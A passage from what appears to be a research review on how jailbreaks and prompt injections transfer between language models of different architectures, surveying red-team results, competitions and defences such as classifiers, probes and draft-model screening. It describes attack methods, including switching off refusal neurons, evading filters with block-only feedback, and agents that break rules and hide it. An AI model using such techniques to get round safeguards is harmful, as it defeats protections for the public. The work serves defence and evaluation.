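| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | Diffusion, from Qwen2.5 | 88.8% | 93% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion, from Qwen2.5 | 85.9% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Autoregressive | 77.1% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Autoregressive, commercial | 76.6% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Autoregressive, commercial | 71.4% | 68% |
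| GPT-5.4 Nano | Autoregressive, commercial | 69.9% | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Autoregressive, commercial | 52.4% | 32% |

A request counted as a success if any of five prompts worked. If the five were independent, Claude's 52.4% success rate would correspond to about 14% per prompt. The commercial targets were also small, inexpensive models rather than their developers' strongest.

The first three rows are the most informative about architecture. Fast-dLLM and Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and were trained to generate text by filling in masked positions. On the larger set of requests, the success rates for all three models were within three percentage points of each other. The models also differ in their further training, and allowing five attempts may hide differences, but the change in how Fast-dLLM and Dream generate text doesn't seem to have protected them.

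Part of the attack's success comes from general tricks such as role-play and milder wording. In a test on 100 requests, prompts with milder wording but no guidance from LLaDA's internals succeeded on 43% of them against Llama 3 8B, 53% against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 88% against Gemma 3 1B. Adding the guidance raised these rates to 86%, 84% and 96%. Guidance from a diffusion model's internals therefore helped against autoregressive models, though much less against Gemma.

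Dumitrescu and colleagues say the attacks transfer consistently to open models because of shared fine-tuning data and safety methods. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Success rates on the Google and OpenAI models were not much lower than on Llama 3 8B, so the explanation would also have to cover companies that don't publish their fine-tuning data. Angell and colleagues' experiments support another cause of transfer, shared representations, which could produce the same results. A test would need target models whose training data overlap with LLaDA's by known amounts.

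Ancestry matters more clearly for attacks on a model's internals. The researchers identified neurons in Qwen2.5 that respond to harmful requests, then switched off the neurons at the same positions in its diffusion descendants. Dream then complied with 73.2% of harmful requests, up from 1.9%, and Fast-dLLM with 86.3%, up from 7.0%. Neither model lost much mathematical ability. Between 31% and 42% of the neurons identified in each descendant matched Qwen2.5's.

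None of LLaDA's neurons matched, but LLaDA may still refuse in the same way. According to Gupta and colleagues' theory, two independently trained networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Dream and Fast-dLLM inherited Qwen2.5's neuron order along with its weights.

Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that developers could shuffle the neurons when they convert an autoregressive model. The converted model would behave the same, but attackers could not reuse a list of neurons from the original. An attacker with white-box access could still search the new model directly, and a direct search raised the attack success rate on Dream to 86.6%.

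### Defences for diffusion models

Adding a safety reminder to the prompt, a defence from earlier work on autoregressive models, hardly helps. With the reminder, Gan and colleagues' recast material still succeeded on 69.5% to 72.0% of HarmBench requests across three models. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded more often than it did without the reminder.

Wang and colleagues tried to make better use of the refusal words the models already predict. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a word from a list associated with refusal was at some point the top prediction for an early position, but the model committed to such a word in only 4.1%. Dream's figures were 96% and 2.0%. These numbers may exaggerate how close the models came to refusing, because Dream's list includes ordinary words such as "really" and "information". In safe answers, refusal words remained the top prediction for about three to four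 times as long.

Their defence commits a refusal word early if the signal persists for several steps. It requires no retraining and barely affects general ability, but the gains are modest. On HarmBench, it reduced DIJA's success from 40.5% to 34.0% on LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.75% on Dream. In their JailbreakBench tests, DIJA succeeded on only 8% of requests to LLaDA even without the defence, a tenth of the rate Wen and colleagues reported, so these results are hard to compare with other work. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes another method that needs no retraining. It randomly masks some words again and checks the text block by block.

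Retraining has had larger effects. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA to refuse DIJA prompts, which reduced the attack's success rate on JailbreakBench from 81% to 25%. This test favoured the defence because the training used the same kind of attack. The model also lost about five points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, addresses the weakness they had measured. During training, they mask random parts of harmful answers and teach the model to put an end-of-text marker in every gap. The model therefore learns to stop at any position and any step, not just at the opening. This table gives attack success before and after A2D:

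| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIJA | 82.9% → 1.3% | 82.7% → 3.5% | 84.4% → 0.0% |
| PAIR | 77.5% → 12.3% | 70.6% → 11.3% | 11.0% → 3.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% → 16.7% | 58.3% → 22.1% | 41.5% → 9.4% |

It also protected against attacks developed for autoregressive models, though less completely. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding fell by at most about two points, and coding scores rose on both LLaDA models. The defended model refused none of the harmless but harmful-looking requests in the XSTest benchmark. Ordinary preference learning protected much less against DIJA, which still succeeded on 45% to 73% of requests.

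A2D did less well in Ma and colleagues' tests. They reproduced a Dream model defended with A2D, and DIJA succeeded on 26% of requests, compared with none in the original study, so their reproduction may have been weaker. More seriously, their own attack succeeded on 85% of requests despite the defence. It adapts to each request, learns from earlier successes, and needs control over masked positions but no access to the weights.

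The same contrast appears on LLaDA 2.0-mini, a newer model with better safety training. DIJA succeeded on 20.7% of HarmBench requests, barely more than the 19.1% that the model answered without any attack, while the adaptive attack succeeded on 78.0%. A low success rate for DIJA is therefore weak evidence of how these models would fare against an attacker who changes approach after a refusal.

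## Observation of deployed systems

Researchers can inspect the design of an open model, but most people use commercial systems from a few large vendors. Governments, security companies and competition entrants have attacked those systems on a large scale. Their results show how widely an attack can work, though the testers seldom know how the systems are built.

### Universal jailbreaks in government tests

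The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests companies' safeguards by trying to defeat them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested in this way. AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on a range of malicious requests to one model, so this finding doesn't mean that a single jailbreak works on every system.

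These weren't hollow successes. Under attack, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

AISI measures resistance by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, this time differed by a factor of about 40 between two leading systems released six months apart. The first was broken in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. This suggests that known jailbreaks did not transfer well to the second system.

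UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences. Models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Companies defend most heavily against biological misuse, and the same system can be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the expert time an attacker needs.

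### Competitions that measured transfer

The best evidence on whether attacks transfer between commercial systems comes from two public competitions on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Participants attacked AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Many of the attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the agent reads. An agent can follow hidden instructions even if its refusal training is sound, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

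*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break a rule, such as keeping medical records private. Messages typed directly to the agent, which are closer to ordinary jailbreaks, succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for hidden instructions.

The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the 44 scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke the rules in nearly all of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were among the 19 but had not been in the competition, so every attack that succeeded on them had transferred from another model.

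A single jailbreak prompt, reused with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, even when they differed in size as much as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

The second competition covered only hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed what the agent had done.

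The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including early drafts, so they look lower than the per-request rates in most jailbreak studies. At least one attack worked on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37.

To measure transfer, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Overall, 53% of the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Opus. Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

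| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more, when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection is a simpler explanation. Few attacks beat Opus, so those that did were probably the strongest, and strong attacks should also work on weaker models, whatever weakness they exploit.

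The top row also rests on only 44 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for its lowest rate runs from about 30% to 59%. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which the researchers acknowledge may inflate transfer. Some attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten, which lowers the measured rate, so even an identical copy of the source model would have shown less than 100% transfer.

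The most widely effective group consisted of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They exploited models' tendency to treat planted instructions as having the authority of system commands. This shows that one idea can work on many models with small changes in wording, but not that any single text worked on all nine.

### The same styles of attack on many vendors' models

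In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also attacked it in conversations, where the attacker could change approach after each answer. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table shows seven of the models.

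| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The conversation results show that the same broad strategies can be adapted to models from all five vendors. They don't measure transfer in the strict sense, because the attacker adapted to each model instead of reusing a fixed prompt. Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, while within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

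Those large differences cannot safely be attributed to architecture. The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast are the same model with one setting changed, yet their success rates in conversations differ by about 45 points, more than half the full spread across the 15 models.

The gap between single prompts and conversations is harder to interpret. All three Amazon models did better in conversations, even though an attacker could open a conversation with the same single prompt and then keep trying. The two tests must therefore differ in some other way, such as which requests they include or how they count failed attempts.

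In an earlier study of eight open-weight models, Cisco found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks. The highest success rate was 92.78%, against Mistral Large 2.

In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had bypassed safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. They obtained information about biological weapons by gradually steering the conversations.

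The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, which matches the highest figure in Conley and Chang's study from May. If the figure comes from there, it is for Grok with reasoning off, not any of the three products in the story, and it covers many kinds of harmful request. Conley and Chang also caution that they tested models without the system prompts and filters of finished products. Their rates don't show how often an attack on ChatGPT would succeed.

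*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, tested four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a longer or better-funded attempt might still succeed on those two.

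### From small open models to frontier systems

Transfer is most useful to an attacker who can develop a jailbreak cheaply on a small open model and then use it on a frontier system. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* includes an account of jailbreaks that transferred this way. The episode's description gives no model names or success rates, so it is much weaker evidence than a published experiment.

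The account is plausible, however. Dumitrescu and colleagues used the open diffusion model LLaDA to build prompts that worked on several commercial models, though these were small. In the second Gray Swan competition, attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the two strongest Claude models, but the participants had no particular reason to make those attacks transferable. Someone using an open model to develop attacks on other models would try many and keep the few that transferred.

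Even a very low transfer rate could be enough for such an attacker, because repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. Real attacks often resemble one another, so repeated attempts would raise that chance less than if they were independent. The attacker would also have to make all the attempts without the vendor noticing and closing the account.

### Why success across vendors does not rule out architecture

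If all the models in a test use attention, an attack that depends on attention could succeed on every one of them, and so could an attack that depends only on the models following instructions. The two would produce the same results, so testing models from more vendors wouldn't distinguish them unless some of those models had a different design. Vendors rarely disclose their architectures, and most frontier models may share the same broad one.

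In their abstract, Dziemian and colleagues attribute the widely effective attacks to weaknesses in "instruction following architectures", but in the main text they suggest instruction-following training as a cause. Their results fit either explanation, because models from different vendors may have similar architectures and similar training.

The open-weight models in that competition provide some evidence about architecture. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 VL 235B are mixtures of experts, while SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama, is dense. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked at least 44% of the time on each of them. Many of these attacks therefore don't need a router in the target, whether or not Opus has one. But all four models are transformers that generate text from left to right, so the results don't show whether the attacks transfer to state-space, hybrid or diffusion models.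 For commercial diffusion models, the closest evidence is He and colleagues' test of ten requests on Gemini Diffusion.

A failure to transfer is just as hard to interpret, since safety training, filters and settings also differ between products. Vendors can change a product without notice, so a jailbreak that works one week may fail the next on what appears to be the same system. In the competition's transfer tests, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have changed the architecture, the training or both.

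Later reruns will be even harder to interpret, because the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models. A company may train its next model to resist those attacks, and that model would look robust to transfer even if its architecture were unchanged. An open-weight hybrid would avoid some of these problems, since its architecture is public and its weights stay fixed. The competition's test environment is also public, and the organisers offer to run the full set of attacks on request.

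## How defenders can weigh the two kinds of threat

A company that serves language models has to choose which weaknesses to fix first, usually before anyone knows exactly why an attack works. An architecture-specific attack can be more urgent than an architecture-agnostic one, even though it works on fewer models, because it may succeed more often, do more harm or take longer to fix.

### What decides priority

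The most obvious factor is the share of a company's traffic that goes to models on which the attack works. The access an attack requires matters as much. Xu and colleagues call attacks that run as text a broad threat with a low barrier to entry, because the attacker needs only a chat window or a public interface. Switching off experts or removing a refusal direction requires control of the running model, so a hosted service can give these attacks low priority. They work on open-weight models, but anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones in UK AISI's tests.

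Other attacks need white-box access to build but can be sent to the target as text prompts. Their danger depends on whether attackers can download a model from the same family as the target. For example, suffixes built on one mixture-of-experts model often worked on others in its family. A vendor that releases open weights from the same family as its commercial model therefore lets attackers develop and test attacks without being observed.

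The harm from a successful attack can outweigh every other factor. In a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. A jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw before its disclosure in 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects that flaw. The scale counts the tasks a jailbreak works on but not the models, so a company would have to factor in the number of models itself.

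A case from June 2026 shows how much a jailbreak's publicity can differ from its harm. Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the right question to ask about any jailbreak is whether weaker models could produce the same result without one.

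That case was also easy to fix. Within three weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, although it also flags more harmless coding requests. Other fixes require retraining the model or changing its design. Anthropic's scale allows a higher rating when an attack exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch. Many architecture-agnostic attacks would qualify because they exploit the model's ability to follow instructions, and a model without that ability would be useless. An attack on a fixed-size memory might also qualify if the only remedy were to add attention layers.

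### A worked example

Suppose a company runs several model architectures. An architecture-agnostic attack succeeds on 30% of harmful requests to each of them. An architecture-specific attack succeeds on 70%, but only against one architecture that handles 20% of the traffic. Both attacks are sent as text, and each success does equal harm.

| Attack | Success on exposed models | Traffic exposed | Overall success |
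|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Specific, today | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| Specific, after the whole fleet moves to that design | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The agnostic attack is the higher priority today. If the company moves its whole fleet to the vulnerable design, the architecture-specific attack becomes the higher priority, even if neither attack changes. The two are equal in priority when the design carries 30/70, or about 43%, of the traffic. Since a fix for the architecture-specific attack can take months, the company should start on it well before the migration reaches that point.

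The cost of the fixes can also change which attack to fix first. If fixing the agnostic attack costs three times as much as fixing the specific one, and both fixes work completely, each unit of spending on the agnostic attack lowers the overall attack success rate by 10 percentage points. The same spending on the specific attack lowers it by 14 points, so the specific attack takes priority even at 20% of traffic.

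These averages assume that attackers' requests are spread across the models like everyone else's. If customers can choose a model, an attacker will go straight to the vulnerable one and succeed 70% of the time. Assigning models at random helps only a little. Suppose each attack either always works on a given request or never does, and the attacker sends every request n times. Retrying doesn't help the agnostic attack, which stays at 30%, but it gives the specific attack more chances to reach the vulnerable design:

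overall success = 0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

The figure is 14% for one try, 25% for two and 34% for three. Traffic share is therefore a reasonable guide to casual misuse but understates the threat from a determined attacker.

### What each defence depends on

A defence that works only from text can stay in place when the model behind it changes. Others need more work.

| Defence | What it works from | After a change of architecture |
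|---|---|---|
| Filter on prompts and answers | Text | Keep, but retest |
| Screening on a small draft model | Text and a separate model | Keep, but retest |
| Monitoring across many requests | Patterns in traffic | Keep |
| Self-assessment | The model's own judgement | Measure again |
| Probe | The model's activations | Refit |
| Safety training | The model's weights | Repeat |
| Training aimed at routing or masked generation | One component | Useful only if the new model has the component |

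The best-studied filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained on synthetic examples to recognise content forbidden by written rules, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They run separately from the model they protect, so overcoming the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Anthropic emphasised this point. The first version reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic, but increased computation by 23.7%. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

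*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less computation. The original system judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was visible only in the two together. The researchers replaced it with a single filter that reads the whole exchange. To save computation, they then put a lighter filter in front, which passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the lighter filter is a probe on the protected model's activations.

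Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. The table shows how many jailbreaks worked on more than five of the questions. It also shows compute use relative to the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design.

| System | Computing cost | Jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
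| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, text only | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less than the older design, but it is less certain that it is more robust. It let through 0.005 serious jailbreaks per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. The new rate is based on only one discovery, however, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028. The two systems also protected different Claude models and weren't tested on all the same questions. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in reasonable detail.

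Filters can also make attacks less useful by forcing attackers to disguise their requests. Two attacks that did this cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

The version that needs the least computation depends partly on the protected model's design, because its probe supplies 55% of the final score for exchanges that reach the second stage and would have to be refitted for a new model. In the meantime, a company could use the text-only version, which needs about eight times as much computation. Probes need little computation because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

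Text-only filters may need changes too if the new model doesn't write from left to right. The exchange filter checks an answer while the model is writing it, so it can stop a harmful answer early. A diffusion model's unfinished answer is full of gaps, so the filter would have to read incomplete text reliably or wait for the whole answer.

### Where filters fail

Filters are themselves models that attackers can target directly. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated black-box attack whose only feedback is whether the service blocks each input. Against Constitutional Classifiers, apparently the first generation, it raised the average score for detail in harmful answers from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with extra prompting. This took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Against GPT-5's input filter, the average score was 75.6%, at a cost of about $210 for 800,000 queries.

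The attack is harder than its low price suggests. UK AISI spent months developing it and used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who triggered a filter hundreds of thousands of times would probably lose access. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because better filtering of individual requests may not be enough.

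Such monitoring is harder when a vendor doesn't keep its customers' conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that entered public beta in November 2026 and looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

Filters that work with any architecture also have a drawback. If a company puts the same filter in front of every model, an attack that gets past it for one model will get past it for all of them, even if the models have nothing in common. The attacker still has to jailbreak each model, but UK AISI found this much easier than defeating the filters.

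Filters also protect only the traffic that passes through them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the chats ran without these filters for 11 months. Protection also varies by subject. According to Davies, jailbreaking a system takes five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The results for Constitutional Classifiers are therefore weak evidence about protection against fraud or harassment.

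Wider coverage tends to block more legitimate work. When a biology question triggers Claude Fable 5's filter, the question goes to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these handovers by about 85%, which suggests that the earlier filter caught many ordinary questions about health and education.

### Screening prompts on a small draft model

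Transfer usually helps attackers, but Cai and colleagues proposed using it for defence in 2026. Before a prompt reaches the main model, a small draft model answers it 20 times. An existing filter, LlamaGuard 2, checks the drafts, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags at least four as unsafe. The draft models had 125 or 135 million parameters, while the largest main model had 72 billion.

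The better draft model reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with running LlamaGuard 2 on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN. Compared with checking the main model's finished answer, the average reduction was 17.4%. The standard deviation was 44.7%, so large that screening with the draft model must have missed more attacks in some combinations.

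Speed is the stronger argument for the method. Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject a jailbreak, while checking a finished answer from Qwen1.5 72B could take more than 334 seconds because the main model had to write it first.

The difference between the two attacks matches how well they transferred. GCG prompts built on a large model often also worked on the smallest models, with a strict transfer rate as high as 88%. AutoDAN's rate was mostly below 20% and peaked at 53%.

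But jailbreak transfer may not be the whole explanation. OPT-125M, the better draft model, never had safety training, so it may continue a harmful request even without a jailbreak. Cai and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, so their results don't show how often the draft model gives unsafe answers to plain harmful requests.

If the method works because the draft model lacks safety training, screening could catch some architecture-specific attacks. The draft model, OPT-125M, has no router for a router-steering suffix to act on, but it could still respond to the readable request beside the suffix. The method should do worse on encoded or elaborately disguised requests that only a strong model can decode. Testing both kinds of prompt would show which explanation is right.

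The system also wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts, the same share as LlamaGuard 2 alone. At that rate, it would refuse 20,000 of every million harmless requests, while the latest Constitutional Classifiers refuse about 500 per million requests of any kind. The real rate could be higher than 2%, since Cai and colleagues report an accuracy of 95% at a threshold that should block slightly fewer prompts.

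They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. They argue that such attacks would be difficult because the draft and main models split text into different tokens. This hinders gradient searches like GCG, but not someone who rewrites a prompt by hand. UK AISI's attack also shows that a filter can be vulnerable to an attacker who sees only whether it blocks each prompt.

### Defences tied to one model

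Safety training is the most common kind of defence in Xu and colleagues' survey. It adds little computation to each answer, but developers have to repeat it for every model. They also have to refit probes for each model, although the experiments on Falcon-Mamba suggest that a rotation from an older model can help when labelled examples are scarce. Training that spreads safety across experts, or that teaches a diffusion model to stop at any position, addresses a weakness that other designs may not have.

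Self-assessment depends on the model in another way. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to assess each conversation immediately after it answers. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%, which is too high for automatic blocking but may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to review more closely. The method needs no separate model, and its accuracy should improve as the main model does.

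Changing the architecture could weaken self-assessment, which takes little compute because the model has already stored the conversation and can reread it through attention. A pure state-space model can't reread the conversation, so it couldn't assess anything that a trigger had erased from its memory. A separate filter that reads the original text would not have this problem, and neither would CLASP, which screens text for such triggers.

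### Running several architectures side by side

Using several designs would limit a specific attack to part of the traffic. With three designs carrying equal shares, the specific attack from the worked example would succeed on about 23% of requests instead of 70%. The agnostic attack would still succeed on 30%.

But each design can also have its own flaws. Suppose each has a 20% chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw, independently of the others.

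| | One design | Three designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one design has a serious flaw | 20% | 49% |
| Chance that every design has one | 20% | 0.8% |
| Average share of traffic exposed | 20% | 20% |

Running three designs replaces a moderate risk of total failure with a high risk of partial failure, without reducing average exposure. This helps a company that wants to keep serving customers while it repairs one model. But if a single successful jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, running three designs is worse than running one, because the attacker needs only one of them to be vulnerable. The company also has three models to train, test and monitor.

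Diversity is more useful when different systems check the same request. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, 10% still do.

The closest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that the errors of a probe and a separate filter overlapped less than those of two separate filters. Combining the probe with a small filter stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which favours every combination somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well. They compared detection methods rather than architectures, so the result doesn't show that a Mamba filter and a transformer filter would make different mistakes. Many attacks work on very different models, so errors across architectures may overlap a good deal.

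### A test plan for a change of architecture

A company that replaces a transformer with a hybrid, for example, can't assume that either its old weaknesses or its old protections carry over. A reasonable plan has six steps:

1. Measure both models without attacks. Send plain harmful requests, harmless ones and harmless ones that look harmful, with as many attempts per request as the attacks will get. Mia and colleagues recommend judging a defence by how much it adds to the model's own safety, and including over-refusal and delay among its costs.
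2. Rerun every known attack. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives an example from the AI security group 0DIN. It found that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension of Fable 5 cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum.
3. Adapt the attacks to the new format. Otherwise, direct prompts may fail where recast material would succeed, as happened in one set of tests on diffusion models.
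4. Attack the new component, with a control: a dense model from the same family for a router, or harmless text of the same length for a memory trigger.
5. Refit the probes and recalibrate the filters, then attack the complete system. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's plans, memory and tool use can be unsafe even when a filter makes its final answer safe, so testers should check those too.
6. Have people label a sample of answers from each model, to check that the judge's errors are similar on both.

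The number of test requests matters as much as the number of attacks. If an attack fails on all 100 requests, its true success rate could still be about 3%. That rate may be tolerable for mild profanity but not for help with a biological weapon.

### Why failed transfer is not evidence of robustness

The second step takes the least work, but it isn't enough on its own, even if the old attacks fail. An attack can fail because it relied on a quirk of its source model, because the tokenizer split it differently or because the new model couldn't decode it. None of these protects the model from an attack built for it, as the early image experiments showed.

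A simple calculation shows how little a failed transfer reveals. Suppose a company thinks its new model is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable. A borrowed attack would succeed on 10% of vulnerable models and 1% of robust ones. If it fails, the probability that the model is robust rises only from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

Now suppose that skilled testers attack the model directly, and that such an effort would succeed on 90% of vulnerable models and 20% of robust ones. If they fail, the probability rises to

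0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 89%.

Repeating the first test with ten borrowed attacks would raise the probability to about 72%, but only if their failures were independent. Ten suffixes built on the same source model would probably fail for the same reason, so the tenth failure would add almost no evidence beyond the first.
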